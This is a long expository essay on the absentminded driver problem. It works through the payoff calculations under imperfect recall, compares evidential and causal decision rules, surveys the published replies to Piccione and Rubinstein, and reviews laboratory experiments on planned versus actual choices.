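# The absentminded driver and the penalty shoot-out: evidential and causal choice under imperfect recall

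## The driver who cannot tell his exits apart

The absentminded driver is a problem in decision theory and game theory about a person who can face the same choice twice on one journey and cannot tell whether he has faced it before. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) introduced the problem to show that some familiar ideas about rational planning depend on the planner having a good memory. Two established decision rules treat the driver's choice differently. The evidential rule counts a choice at one intersection as a choice at both, while the causal rule counts it only at the intersection where he makes it. The rules differ in the same way in games with an opponent, such as a penalty shoot-out in which the shooter has to pick a side twice and cannot tell whether she is picking for the first or second time.

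A man sits in a bar late at night, planning his drive home on the motorway. The second exit leads to his house (payoff 4), and the first leads into a disastrous area (payoff 0). If he drives past both, he cannot turn back and spends the night in a motel at the end of the road (payoff 1). The two intersections look alike, and he knows that at either one he will be unable to tell whether he has already passed the other. Piccione and Rubinstein suggest that readers who find this hard to believe with two exits imagine the seventeenth instead. The driver may not use a note on the dashboard or any other external aid. The payoffs are utilities, so an even chance of 4 or 0 is worth 2 to him.

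### The road as a game tree

Game theorists draw a problem like this as a tree. The driver's tree has two decision points, one for each intersection, and three endings. At the first decision point, the exit branch leads to the ending worth 0 and the continue branch leads to the second decision point. From there, exit leads to the ending worth 4 and continue to the ending worth 1. There is no opponent, and nothing is left to chance unless the driver chooses to toss a coin. Apart from the results of any tosses, he can be unsure only of where he is.

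The tree represents that uncertainty as an information set, a group of decision points that the player cannot tell apart when choosing. Both intersections belong to the same information set. The driver knows the whole tree and which information set he has reached, but not which point within it. A strategy therefore assigns an action to each information set rather than to each decision point, so he cannot carry out the plan of continuing at the first intersection and exiting at the second, which would take him home every time.

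Information sets with several points are common in ordinary games. A poker player cannot see her opponent's cards, so she cannot distinguish the many deals that differ only in those cards. She never had that information, whereas a player with imperfect recall forgets something she once knew or did. The mathematician Harold Kuhn introduced the opposite condition, perfect recall, in 1953. *Characterizations of Perfect Recall*, by Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, quotes his definition, in which the rules of the game allow each player to remember everything he knew at earlier moves and all his choices there.

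Piccione and Rubinstein define perfect recall using the player's experience at each decision point. This experience is the ordered list of information sets he has been through and the actions he took in them, ending with his current information set. A problem has perfect recall if the player's experience is the same at any two points in the same information set. The driver has only one information set, *d*. His experience is (*d*) at the first intersection and (*d*, continue, *d*) at the second. These lists differ, so the problem has imperfect recall.

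In most cases of imperfect recall, unlike this one, the player passes through each information set at most once. For example, she might see how a coin landed, make a choice, and forget the coin by the time she makes a second choice, or she might forget which way she turned at the start. Absentmindedness is the kind of imperfect recall in which one play of the game can pass through the same information set more than once. As Battigalli and Generoso (2021) put it in *Information Flows and Memory in Games*, the absentminded player forgets not just what she did but whether she did anything at all.

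Kuhn's 1953 definition of a game excludes the driver's tree because, as Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger point out, it requires that no path through the tree meet the same information set twice. In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, Itzhak Gilboa argues that theorists can and should set up decision problems to meet this requirement. Battigalli and Generoso object instead that an information set in the standard formalism can mix the rules of the game with the player's mental abilities. Forgetting seems to belong to the player's mental abilities, since it is hard to see how the rules of a game could stop anyone from remembering.

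The driver's tree is still worth keeping, because it also fits agents who need not have forgotten anything in the everyday sense. A driver may picture every intersection perfectly and still be unable to work out that this is the seventeenth. In 1957 the mathematician J. R. Isbell had in mind an organisation whose many agents share the same interests and follow one set of simple instructions at different times. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, add teams that can barely communicate, and computer programs that run first in a simulation and then in the real world without knowing how they acted the first time.

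### The plan made in the bar

Suppose first that the driver must settle on a definite action. If he plans to exit, he will turn off at the first intersection and get a payoff of 0, whereas if he plans to continue, he will reach the motel and get a payoff of 1. So he should plan to continue, even though this means he will never get home.

He can do better by leaving the matter partly to chance. A behavioural strategy gives a probability for each action at each information set, and the player draws afresh at every visit. For the driver this comes down to one number, the probability *p* that he continues. He might carry a weighted coin and toss it whenever he sees an intersection. The two tosses are independent, so the three endings have these probabilities:

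| Ending | What the driver does | Probability | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disastrous area | exits at the first intersection | 1 − p | 0 |
| Home | continues, then exits | p(1 − p) | 4 |
| Motel | continues twice | p² | 1 |

Multiplying each payoff by its probability and adding up gives the ex ante payoff, the expected payoff of the strategy as the driver calculates it before he sets off:

U(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

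The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3, where U = 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3. The driver should therefore continue with probability 2/3 and exit with probability 1/3. A fair coin is nearly as good, at 1.25, and any p strictly between 1/3 and 1 beats the payoff of 1 from always continuing to the motel.

Even under the best plan, p = 2/3, the driver gets home on only two ninths of his trips. He ends up in the disastrous area on a third of them and at the motel on four ninths. A fair coin would get him home slightly more often, on a quarter of trips, but would send him into the disastrous area on half.

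Randomising rarely helps someone who has no opponent to outguess, but it can help the driver because he is absentminded. Isbell proved in 1957, and Piccione and Rubinstein prove again, that a player can do just as well with a deterministic plan if no play meets an information set twice. Each probability the player chooses then enters the calculation of any ending at most once, so with the other probabilities fixed, the expected payoff is a straight line in that one. A straight line is never higher in the middle than at its higher end, so the player can move each probability in turn to 0 or 1 without lowering the expected payoff, until a deterministic plan remains. The driver uses the same *p* twice on one road, which puts a p² into the formula. His expected payoff is therefore a curve, which can peak at a probability between 0 and 1.

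For this, the driver has to make the draws on the road. If he tosses one coin in the bar and then sticks to "always exit" or "always continue" (a mixed strategy), his expected payoff is only an average of 0 and 1.

The converse also holds. Any tree with absentmindedness has an ending that requires two different actions at the same information set. If that ending pays 1 and every other ending pays 0, no deterministic plan can reach it, but any strategy that gives every action some chance reaches it with positive probability. Tewolde and colleagues use such a driver, with three identical decision points and a payoff of 6 for continuing twice and then exiting. His ex ante payoff is 6p²(1 − p). Both deterministic plans earn 0, and his maximum is 8/9, again at p = 2/3.

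### Does choosing here count as choosing there?

Nobody disputes the arithmetic so far. Disagreement starts when the driver reaches an intersection and considers what would happen if he exited or continued. His answer depends on what he thinks his present choice implies about what he does at the other intersection.

Decision theorists know this kind of question from Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist who thought of it. An agent sees a transparent box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box, and she may take the opaque box alone or both. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he predicted that she would take it alone, and nothing if he predicted that she would take both. Suppose he is right nine times in ten, whichever she does. Her expected payoff is then $900,000 given that she takes one box and $101,000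 given that she takes both. Evidential decision theory goes by these conditional expectations and recommends taking one box. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because her choice cannot change what is already in the opaque box, and whatever is there, taking both gets her $1,000 more.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* defends taking both boxes on the ground that a good decision aims at good outcomes, not mere signs of them. Those who would take one box reply that people who do so end up richer. Causal theorists answer that the problem happens to reward irrational people. The two sides have exchanged much the same arguments for decades.

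A second example in the same entry is closer to the driver's problem. Two isolated players face a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, though both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. The players are psychological twins who know that they think alike. If one cooperates, that is excellent evidence that the other does too, but it does not cause the other to cooperate. The driver at the other intersection is like such a twin, with the same mind, information and plan. The analogy is imperfect because the driver's choice at the first intersection determines whether he reaches the second, but continuing does not cause him to take any particular action there.

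Tewolde and colleagues state the two theories as precise rules for an information set that the player can visit more than once. Under the evidential rule (EDT), the driver evaluates a choice as if he also made it at every other visit to the same information set, because choosing it now is evidence that he chooses it there too. Under the causal rule (CDT), he evaluates the choice as if he made it only at the current visit and holds his behaviour at all other visits fixed, because his choice now does not change how he acts at the other intersection.

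The difference is clearest for a driver who plans always to exit. He reaches an intersection, which must be the first, and considers continuing. Under the evidential rule, continuing here means continuing at the next intersection too, so he would end up at the motel, with a payoff of 1. Under the causal rule, he would continue once and then exit at the next intersection as planned, which takes him home, with a payoff of 4. Both rules favour continuing, since exiting gives him 0. But he could not have planned the causal rule's route in the bar. Tewolde and colleagues note that this is a general feature of the causal rule under absentmindedness. A player who departs from her strategy on only one visit acts differently at different points of one information set, and no behavioural strategy describes that. This need not count against the rule, since a single act is not a plan, but it means that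 the causal driver uses something other than the curve U(p) to compare his options.

Now suppose the driver plans always to continue and is considering exiting. The evidential rule still gives exiting a definite value of 0, because if he exits at every intersection, he leaves at the first. For the causal driver, a single exit is worth 0 at the first intersection and 4 at the second, so he cannot value it without some idea of where he is.

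### Which intersection is this?

He needs, in other words, a credence: a degree of belief that this is the first intersection. The most direct way to get one is to count visits. Imagine that he makes the trip a hundred times and continues with probability *p* at each intersection. He arrives at the first intersection a hundred times and at the second about 100p times. Of all his arrivals at an intersection, the share that are arrivals at the first is

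1/(1 + p).

If the driver always exits, the probability that he is at the first exit is 1, since he never reaches the second. It is 2/3 if he decides by a fair coin, 3/5 under the best plan of p = 2/3, and 1/2 if he always continues. Piccione and Rubinstein call such beliefs consistent with the strategy, and define them for any information set as the long-run proportion of visits that fall on each decision point.

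The formula looks like Bayes' rule, the standard way of updating a probability on new information, but Piccione and Rubinstein warn that the resemblance is only notational. The denominator in Bayes' rule is ordinarily the probability of what one has learnt, which cannot exceed 1. Here it is 1 + p, the expected number of visits, because both visits happen on a trip where the driver continues. Another method divides the probability of each whole journey among that journey's visits, which gives different numbers, and they say they have no firm view about which method is right.

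Under either method, the credence depends on *p*, which the driver is still choosing. The statistician Leonard Savage built his theory of rational choice on states of the world that do not depend on what the agent does. Whether the driver is at the second intersection does depend on what he does, because he gets there only by continuing at the first. Piccione and Rubinstein calculated that a driver who arrives at an intersection with consistent beliefs has reason to abandon the plan he rightly judged best in the bar. They thought one way out of this puzzle might be to give up maximising expected payoff in such cases. Aumann, Hart and Perry agreed in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that he reasons differently on the road than in the bar, but denied that this was paradoxical.

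## Whether the driver has reason to change his plan

Piccione and Rubinstein first make their argument for a driver who cannot randomise. In the bar, he plans to continue at both intersections, which takes him to the motel for a payoff of 1. Under this plan he will pass both intersections, so when he reaches one, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting would give him 0 at the first and 4 at the second, for an expected payoff of 2. This is more than he would get at the motel, so he now wants to exit.

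People usually drop a good plan because their tastes have changed or they have learnt something unexpected. Neither has happened to the driver. He still wants what he wanted in the bar, and he knew there that he would come to an intersection. He also cannot settle on exiting. If he exits whenever he sees an intersection, he would have left the motorway at the first one, so he must be at the first one now and ought to continue.

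A weighted coin gets him out of this circle, but he still wants to change his plan. Write α for his credence that he is at the first intersection. If he is there, continuing with probability *p* from now on is worth 4p − 3p², just as it was in the bar. If he is at the second, he has one choice left, worth 4(1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p. Altogether he expects

α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p).

This expected payoff is highest at *p* = (7α − 3)/(6α), or at 0 if α is below 3/7. The best *p* is 2/3, the plan he made in the bar, only when α = 1, meaning he is certain that he has not yet passed an exit. But a driver who follows that plan should have a credence of only 3/5 that he has not yet passed an exit, which makes the best *p* 1/3. He expects 9/5 if he switches to 1/3 and 8/5 if he keeps to 2/3.

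Piccione and Rubinstein see a conflict here between two reasonable principles. One is that someone who has chosen the best plan need not check it again unless his information or preferences change. The other is that he should always maximise his expected payoff given what he believes.

### Where the extra fifth comes from

At the first intersection, switching to a 1/3 chance of continuing lowers the trip's value from 4/3 to 1. At the second, it raises the value from 2 to 3, because the driver is then more likely to turn off for home. With the loss weighted by 3/5 and the gain by 2/5, the net gain from switching is 1/5.

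To get this result, he has to treat the two intersections differently. If he is at the first, he assumes he will also use the new probability at the second. If he is at the second, he assumes he used the old probability at the first, which is how he got the credence of 3/5. But he had the same information and reasons at the first intersection as he has at the second. If the argument for switching is good, it was also good at the first intersection, and he would already have switched there.

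A driver who switches at every intersection continues with probability 1/3 each time, so his expected payoff is 4/3 − 1/3 = 1. Keeping the plan would have given him 4/3, and he does no better than if he always drove on to the motel.

He would not stay at 1/3 either. A driver who continues with probability 1/3 should be 3/4 confident that he is at the first intersection, so his best probability of continuing is 1/2. From there he would move to 5/12. With these payoffs, each revision replaces the probability of continuing, *p*, with 2/3 − p/2, and the sequence converges to 4/9. Piccione and Rubinstein call a plan time consistent if the driver, on reaching an information set, never has reason to prefer another plan for the rest of the journey. The only such plan here is to exit with probability 5/9. Its ex ante payoff is 32/27, or about 1.19, which is lower than that of the original plan he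 would want to drop.

Piccione and Rubinstein's driver counts his choice as applying at the current intersection and any ahead of him, but not at one he has passed. This reasoning follows neither the evidential rule nor the causal rule.

### What the driver controls

*Games and Economic Behavior* published the original paper in 1997 with several replies and a response to them. In their response, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) sort the replies by whether the driver makes a plan before he sets off, and by whether he can control at one intersection what he does at another. Most of those who replied defended the plan of continuing with probability 2/3. In *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall*, Battigalli (1997) did so by limiting what the driver can change once he is on the road, and others set different limits.

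| Who | What the driver settles when he chooses at an intersection | Probability of continuing that he has no reason to change |
|---|---|---|
| Piccione and Rubinstein, original calculation | His action there and at any later intersection | 4/9 |
| Battigalli | His action there, and his behaviour in situations that his plan rules out | 2/3 |
| Halpern | Everything from there on, but he reconsiders only at the first intersection | 2/3 |
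| Gilboa | The action of one of two separate agents | 2/3 |
| Aumann, Hart and Perry | His action there only | 2/3 |

Battigalli explains his view with a game that involves forgetting but not absentmindedness. A player can take 3 at once or enter a game of chance. If she enters, she receives 2 and sees whether a random draw comes out left or right, which are equally likely. She can then stop and keep the 2, or go on. If she goes on, she forgets the draw and has to guess it. She ends with 5 if she correctly guesses left, 6 if she correctly guesses right, and nothing if she guesses wrong. Her best plan is to enter, stop after left, go on after right and then guess right, for an average of 4.

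Now suppose the draw comes out left. She would like to go on and guess left, for 5. Battigalli questions whether she can plan to do this. When the time comes to guess, she will remember her original plan but not the draw or her change of mind, and under that plan she guesses only if the draw was right. So she will guess right and lose her 2. In his view, a plan is more than a list of instructions, because the player also uses it to work out what happened earlier.

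The same goes for the driver. He may well reach the second intersection if he follows the plan of continuing with probability 2/3, so nothing there would show him that he had changed his mind at the first. He would assume that he had kept to the plan and continue with probability 2/3. So at the first intersection he cannot count on continuing with probability 1/3 at the second.

Battigalli proves that every optimal plan passes his test, but some plans that pass are not optimal. In his game, the player could plan to go on after left, stop after right and guess left, which averages 3.5. She would have no reason to change that plan midway, even though a different plan would have given her 4. The test can show that the driver need not abandon a good plan, but he still has to do the calculation in the bar to find one.

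Piccione and Rubinstein accept this argument for a team whose members cannot communicate, but not for every case of forgetting. They imagine a field officer who can see the enemy and an artillery officer who cannot. The field officer may be unable to describe the enemy's position but still able to send an order to open fire. Similarly, someone might study a long report, forget its contents, and remember only what she decided to do. The tree does not show whether an order can get through when the information behind it cannot, although this is a fact about the situation.

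It is hard to see, though, what sort of order would help the driver. If he switches to 1/3 at the first intersection and remembers the new number, he can tell at the second that he has already changed his plan, so he knows where he is and should exit. Halpern and Pass (2022) make the general point in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall* and credit it to Halpern's 1997 reply. If a player always knows what strategy she is using and may change it as she goes, she can know different things at two points in the same information set, and then the information set no longer describes what she knows.

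If he instead forgets the new number and goes back to his plan, switching at the first intersection affects only that intersection, as Battigalli holds, and as Aumann, Hart and Perry also hold. If he forgets the number but arrives at it again by the same reasoning, he would have reasoned that way at every intersection he had passed, and his credence of 3/5 would be wrong. I can find no version in which the driver stays as forgetful as the problem requires and gets the promised 9/5.

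Piccione and Rubinstein offer a variant that avoids the difficulty. The driver has a program that calculates the best probability of continuing and acts on it at each intersection. Before it acts, he may type "Y" to let it run or "N" to replace it permanently with a program that continues with some fixed probability. If the original program uses 2/3 and he believes he would have typed "Y" at any earlier intersection, his credence that he is at the first intersection is 3/5. Typing "N" then gives him a higher expected payoff for any replacement probability between 0 and 2/3. At 1/3 he again expects 9/5 instead of 8/5.

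But the keyboard gives the driver a new ability, since the replacement program carries his decision to the next intersection, as a note on the dashboard would. Had he known about the keyboard in the bar, he would already have planned to type "N" now and then. Suppose he types "N" with probability 1/4 at each chance, and the replacement program goes on with probability 1/3. With probability 1/4 he hands over to the program at the first intersection, and the rest of the trip is then worth 1 on average. Otherwise he goes on with probability 2/3 to a second intersection worth 2.25 on average. His expected payoff is 1/4 + (3/4)(2/3)(2.25) = 1.375, slightly more than the 4/3 he can expect without the keyboard.

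Halpern lets the driver change the whole of his remaining plan, but only at the first intersection. With α = 1, the formula is again 4p − 3p², and p = 2/3 is again best. One reason to set α = 1 might be that a driver who wants to change his plan would have done so at the first opportunity, so he must be at the first intersection. Piccione and Rubinstein reply that he should then also draw a conclusion from not wanting to change it. If he is happy with his plan, he has no grounds for ruling out the second intersection.

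In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, Gilboa attributes the puzzle to how the problem is modelled. He drops the planning stage and models the problem as a game between two agents of the driver. Each is equally likely to reach an intersection first, and each takes the other's behaviour as given. If both must behave alike, the only equilibrium is to continue with probability 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that the game has another equilibrium, in which one agent exits and the other continues, with an expected payoff of 2, which the driver could never achieve. They also doubt that a driver would think of himself as two people.

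Lipman (1997), in *More Absentmindedness*, finds that Gilboa makes essentially the same argument as Aumann, Hart and Perry. He also objects to an assumption behind much of the debate, that there is one true way to model how a forgetful agent sees his situation. Piccione and Rubinstein agree with him. They ask why the driver, if it would take magic to control a later intersection from here, should believe that a change he makes now is a single exception, when he will face identical circumstances further on. This is a fair question for anyone who holds the driver's choice at the other intersection fixed. But it does not help the argument for switching, because a driver who expects to repeat his choice further on should also expect to have made it already.

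### A trip that gains value on the road

Grove and Halpern noticed that, oddly, even a driver who keeps his plan values the trip more at an intersection than in the bar, although he was certain to reach an intersection. The value rises from 4/3 to 8/5, so before setting off he would think 4/3 a fair price for giving up the trip, but at an intersection he would refuse it.

The higher figure, 8/5, is an average over visits to intersections, not over trips. A trip that ends in the disastrous area includes one visit, while a trip that ends at home or at the motel includes two, so the better endings count twice. Grove and Halpern observe that the two figures agree if the driver divides the probability of each trip among its visits. Suppose that at every intersection he reaches, someone offers him 3/2 to give up the trip. He gets 3/2 a trip if he always accepts, but averages only 4/3 if he always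 refuses because 8/5 is more than the offer.

The driver can value his plan differently once he is on the road without having any reason to drop it. *Remarks on the absentminded driver* also holds that his evaluation of his strategies changes, but that he only appears to be in danger of going back on his plan.

### Choosing a policy

Piccione and Rubinstein call commitment to the plan made in the bar "obviously the normative rule of behavior". They disagree with their critics about a driver who has not committed to the plan and reconsiders it at the intersection.

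One answer is that he should ask the same question at an intersection as he asked in the bar, namely which policy makes the whole trip worth most. A policy is a rule for what to do whenever he sees an intersection. Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma*, an online explainer, repeats the calculation from the bar and arrives at the same plan. The driver does not need willpower or any memory of his decision, because he can work out the answer afresh each time. He also does not need α. He does not know where he is, but his credence about that depends on how he makes his choice, so he cannot fix the credence first and then choose.

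Judging policies from the starting point is more controversial when the agent has since learnt something that matters to her. The driver has learnt no such thing, so his case is easy for this view.

Working the answer out afresh can fail, though, if two policies are equally good. Halpern and Pass describe a game in which nature moves left or right with equal probability. The player sees the move and may stop for a payoff of 2. If she goes on, she forgets the move and has to guess it, getting 3 if she is right and −6 if she is wrong. Her best policy is to go on after only one of the moves and always guess that one, which averages 2.5. She can choose either move, but she has to remember her choice when she guesses. Halpern and Pass suggest that a prudent player who cannot remember it might stop in both cases and take 2. The driver has a single best policy, so he does not face this problem.

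### What people do at the intersection

Levati, Uhl and Zultan (2013), in *Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies*, tested whether people exit more often on the road than they planned to. They discuss two earlier experiments on the driver. In one of these, in 2002, Huck and Müller matched people in pairs, with each pair acting as one driver. Over repeated play, the players learnt to coordinate, so that one exited and the other continued. Huck and Müller did not ask anyone for a plan, and by using two people they built Gilboa's assumption into the experiment.

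In 2009, Deck and Sarangi made participants forget earlier choices by showing them one game tree after another, allowing five seconds for each choice, adding a matching task and presenting every tree twice. Choices departed from the best plan in the direction that Piccione and Rubinstein's calculation predicts. But when Deck and Sarangi asked for plans, participants had to choose either "exit" or "continue" for both intersections, whereas during play they could vary their choice between visits. With payoffs of 1 at the first exit, 5 at the second and 2 for driving on, someone restricted to a single choice should always continue, while someone who can randomise at each intersection should continue with probability 2/3. Participants' choices could therefore differ from their plans even if they hadn't changed their minds.

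Levati and colleagues let people randomise at both stages. The participants, 144 students in Jena, Germany, planned first and drove afterwards. For each of 56 road maps they filled an imaginary urn with 100 balls marked "exit" or "continue", and the computer drew one ball at each intersection. In the driving stage every map came up twice, in mixed order, and participants filled the urn anew each time. Some extra maps brought this stage to 144 decisions, with no time limit. A map came up again even if the participant had exited the first time, but then the second choice did not count. This does not affect the prediction. With the driver's payoffs, the best probability of continuing still falls from 2/3 to 1/3 under Piccione and Rubinstein's calculation.

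For half the participants, the first urn for a map applied to the first intersection and the second urn to the second, so they were absentminded only to the extent that they forgot ("induced"). For the other half, the computer decided at random which urn went with which intersection, so even a perfect memory did not help ("imposed"). Within each half, some participants also had to guess which intersection they were at and bet on the guess, which made four groups of 36.

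One of the maps had the driver's payoffs multiplied by ten. These are the average probabilities of continuing on it:

| Group | Planned | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Induced, with guesses | 78.0% | 44.4% |
| Induced, without guesses | 76.6% | 53.4% |
| Imposed, with guesses | 74.1% | 69.4% |
| Imposed, without guesses | 80.0% | 76.2% |

Ten of the maps had the best payoff at the second exit, as the driver's road does. On all ten, in all four groups, people continued less often on the road than they had planned. The difference was significant at the 5% level in 35 of the 40 comparisons. Across these maps, the probability of continuing on the road was 69.0% of the planned probability in the induced groups and 85.1% in the imposed groups.

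The drop from plan to road was smaller in the imposed groups, but it is less ambiguous evidence of a change of mind. Participants in the induced groups knew that a map they met early on was probably at its first intersection, so they could sensibly continue more often at that stage and exit more often later. Levati and colleagues estimate that true recall was limited to about 2–3%, but participants could use the timing without recalling a map.

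Even the imposed groups leave some doubt about what caused the gap between the two stages, because everyone planned before driving. In the imposed group without guesses, the probability of continuing kept falling during the driving stage, by about 13 percentage points over the 144 decisions, although the order of the decisions didn't affect the payoffs. Tiredness or habit may therefore account for part of the gap. Having half the participants drive first would help to separate these effects from that of the stage itself.

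It is also doubtful that people exited more because they reasoned as Piccione and Rubinstein's driver does. In the imposed group with guesses, participants' guesses about which intersection they were at were no more accurate than a coin toss. Yet on the map with the driver's payoffs, they continued with probability 74.8% when they guessed the first intersection and 59.4% when they guessed the second. On another map, the payoffs were 50 at the first exit, 10 at the second and 30 for driving on. Exiting is best there, and no theory of the driver predicts a change of plan, but the average probability of continuing still rose from 2.1% in the plans to 22.6% on the road. Levati and colleagues suggest that people sometimes act as if they knew which intersection they were at. On this map, someone who believed he was at the second would drive on for 30 rather than exit for 10.

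Someone who thinks the driver should keep his plan can accept all these numbers and regard the extra exits as mistakes, since the participants' plans were not optimal either. The experiments bear more directly on claims about how people think, such as Piccione and Rubinstein's doubt that anyone would see himself as two independent agents, or the idea that a driver at an intersection considers both that it is the first and that it is the second. Many of the students seem to have assumed they were at one of the two and acted on that assumption.

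## The causal rule: choosing at one intersection only

Aumann and colleagues defend the plan made in the bar with two premises, which Piccione and Rubinstein quote in their response. The first is that when the driver is at one intersection, he decides only what to do there, and not what to do at the other, "where he isn't". The second is that he knows he reasons the same way at both intersections. So while he is choosing, he can predict what he does at the other intersection but can't change it. Once he has chosen, the prediction has to match his choice, because he would have chosen the same way there.

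Piccione and Rubinstein's original paper had already described such an approach, treating the player as a collection of separate selves, and had shown that the best plan is consistent with it. They call the two premises plausible but see no compelling reason to treat them as the only way to understand the driver. Separate selves can also settle on a poor combination of choices. Aumann and his co-authors answer that someone so absentminded can coordinate his choices only before he sets off.

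### His choice here and his choice there

Let *b* be the probability that the driver continues at the intersection in front of him, and *c* the probability with which he expects to continue at the other one.

Suppose he is at the first intersection. He gets past it with probability *b*, and the second is then worth 4(1 − c) + c, or 4 − 3c, so his choice is worth b(4 − 3c). If he is at the second intersection, only home and the motel are left, and his choice is worth 4(1 − b) + b, or 4 − 3b. Counting visits, he gives the first intersection a credence of 1/(1 + c) and the second c/(1 + c), though not everyone accepts that way of forming credences. Altogether he expects

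[b(4 − 3c) + c(4 − 3b)]/(1 + c) = (4b − 6bc + 4c)/(1 + c).

In *The Absentminded Driver*, Schwarz (2008) derives the same expression and credits it to Aumann and colleagues. Its slope in *b* is (4 − 6*c*)/(1 + *c*), so the driver does best to continue for certain if *c* is below 2/3 and to exit for certain if *c* is above 2/3.

| Expected probability of continuing at the other intersection (c) | Value of exiting here | Value of continuing here | Better choice |
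|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | continue |
| 1/2 | 4/3 | 2 | continue |
| 2/3 | 8/5 | 8/5 | neither |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | exit |

A driver who expects to exit at the other intersection wants to continue at this one. But he would want to continue at the other one too, so his expectation was wrong. A driver who expects to continue for certain, or to toss a fair coin, is wrong in the same way. Only at c = 2/3, the plan he made in the bar, does he have no reason to depart from what he expected to choose.

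Piccione and Rubinstein's driver wanted to lower his probability of continuing from 2/3 to 1/3 because he expected to gain 1/5. That gain disappears if the change applies only to the intersection where he is. If he is at the first, his expected payoff falls from 4/3 to 2/3, instead of to 1 as it would if he made the change at both. If he is at the second, he still gains 1. He is at the first with probability 3/5 and at the second with probability 2/5, so the expected loss and the expected gain are both 2/5.

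The premise that the driver reasons alike at both intersections is essential. In Gilboa's game between two agents, an agent who continues with probability *b* while the other continues with probability *c* has an expected payoff of ½[*b*(4 − 3*c*) + *c*(4 − 3*b*)], so he compares his options exactly as the driver does. The two agents can settle on different actions, which the driver cannot do, only because the premise does not apply to them.

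A driver who cannot randomise still has no stable choice, because expecting himself to take either action gives him a reason to take the other. Aumann, Hart and Perry do not find this case very interesting. Piccione and Rubinstein think the puzzle is strongest here, since the idea of rational choice does not require that the options include tossing a coin. Schwarz agrees with them, and they seem to be right about the causal rule, because restricting someone's options can make him worse off but should not leave him without a defensible choice.

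The weighted coin is a smaller difficulty. A driver with only a fair coin can still exit with probability exactly 1/3. He tosses the coin twice, starts again if he gets two tails, and exits only on two heads.

### Adding up single visits

The same calculation works for any player and any information set. To evaluate an action, Tewolde and colleagues take each decision point in the information set and multiply the probability of reaching it under the current strategy by the expected payoff of taking the action there once and following the strategy afterwards. They then add up the products.

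For the driver, write *p* for the probability of continuing under his current strategy and *e* for the probability of exiting, which is 1 − p. He always reaches the first intersection, and continuing there is worth 4e + p. He reaches the second with probability *p*, and continuing there is worth 1. The sum for continuing is

1 × (4e + p) + p × 1 = 4e + 2p.

Exiting is worth 0 at the first intersection and 4 at the second, so the sum for exiting is 4p. When p = 2/3, both sums are 8/3. Dividing them by the expected number of visits, 1 + p = 5/3, gives the 8/5 in the table above. For any p, this division doesn't change which action has the higher value.

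These sums are also partial derivatives of the ex ante payoff, which is 4pe + p² when written in terms of both *p* and *e*. The sum for continuing, 4e + 2p, is the derivative with respect to *p*, the rate at which the payoff grows as *p* increases while *e* stays fixed. The sum for exiting, 4p, is the derivative with respect to *e*.

The match follows from the product rule of calculus. The ex ante payoff is a sum with one term for each ending, and each term is the payoff at that ending multiplied by the probability of every action on the way. If the player takes an action twice on the way to an ending, its probability appears twice in the product. Raising that probability slightly changes both factors, and the effect on the product is very nearly the effect of changing the first factor alone plus the effect of changing the second alone. Changing one factor alone means acting differently on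 one visit, which is the change the causal rule evaluates.

Suppose the driver has been tossing a fair coin, for an ex ante payoff of 1.25, and considers continuing with probability 0.51 instead. Changing the probability only at the first intersection would gain him 0.025, and changing it only at the second would lose him 0.015, which sums to a gain of 0.010. Changing it at both would raise the payoff to 1.2597, a gain of 0.0097. The two totals differ slightly because the sum leaves out the interaction between the changes.

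Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, explain what this means for the two decision rules. An evidential deviation changes the strategy on every visit, and when that change is small, the causal sums capture its main effect. The causal and evidential calculations therefore give the same direction for small changes whenever the slope is not zero, but they diverge as the change grows.

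In some problems the choices at the two intersections do not interact, so the causal rule has no interaction to leave out. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Forgetful Passenger*, describe a passenger in a car that exits or continues with equal probability at each of two intersections. He has no control over the car and cannot tell the intersections apart. At each one he can pay $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if the car ends up past both exits. A ticket bought at the first intersection loses $5 on average, and one bought at the second gains $20. The car always reaches the first intersection and reaches the second half the time, so the sum for buying is −5 + ½ × 20, or $5. A passenger who buys at every intersection also earns an average of $5 per trip, because having one ticket does not affect the value of another. Buying is therefore both the best plan and the best choice at an intersection.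 Aumann and colleagues say that this agreement between planning and acting is general.

### The conditions for a best plan

It is general because the conditions for a CDT equilibrium are the first-order conditions for maximising expected utility. In a CDT equilibrium, no player gains by changing her action on a single visit to an information set. So at each information set, every action she uses has the same partial derivative, and no unused action has a higher one. Otherwise, she could gain by moving some probability to the action with the higher derivative.

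These are the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, which apply to the maximum of a smooth function when there are limits on its variables. (Kuhn is Harold Kuhn, who also defined perfect recall.) When the only variable is a probability and the maximum lies strictly between 0 and 1, the slope there must be zero, since otherwise a small step one way or the other would increase the function. If the maximum is at 1, the function may still be rising, and if it is at 0, the function may be falling, because the probability can't go beyond those limits.

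The slope of the driver's ex ante payoff is 4 − 6*p*. Always exiting (*p* = 0) fails the test because the slope there is 4 and he can raise *p*. Always continuing (*p* = 1) fails because the slope there is −2 and he can lower *p*. Between 0 and 1, the slope is zero only at *p* = 2/3. If the motel had the same payoff as home, 4, the ex ante payoff would be 4*p* and its slope would be 4 everywhere. Always continuing would then pass, because he cannot raise *p* above 1.

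Tewolde and colleagues prove that in single-player games, the CDT equilibria are exactly the strategies that meet these conditions. Their later paper extends the result to several players, each of whom takes the others' strategies as given. A best plan always meets the conditions, since no change to it can raise the ex ante payoff. So a causal player who has made the best plan never has a reason to depart from it during play, in the driver's problem or any other game. Other plans can also meet the conditions, even very bad ones such as always exiting on a road where only the third exit gives a reward.

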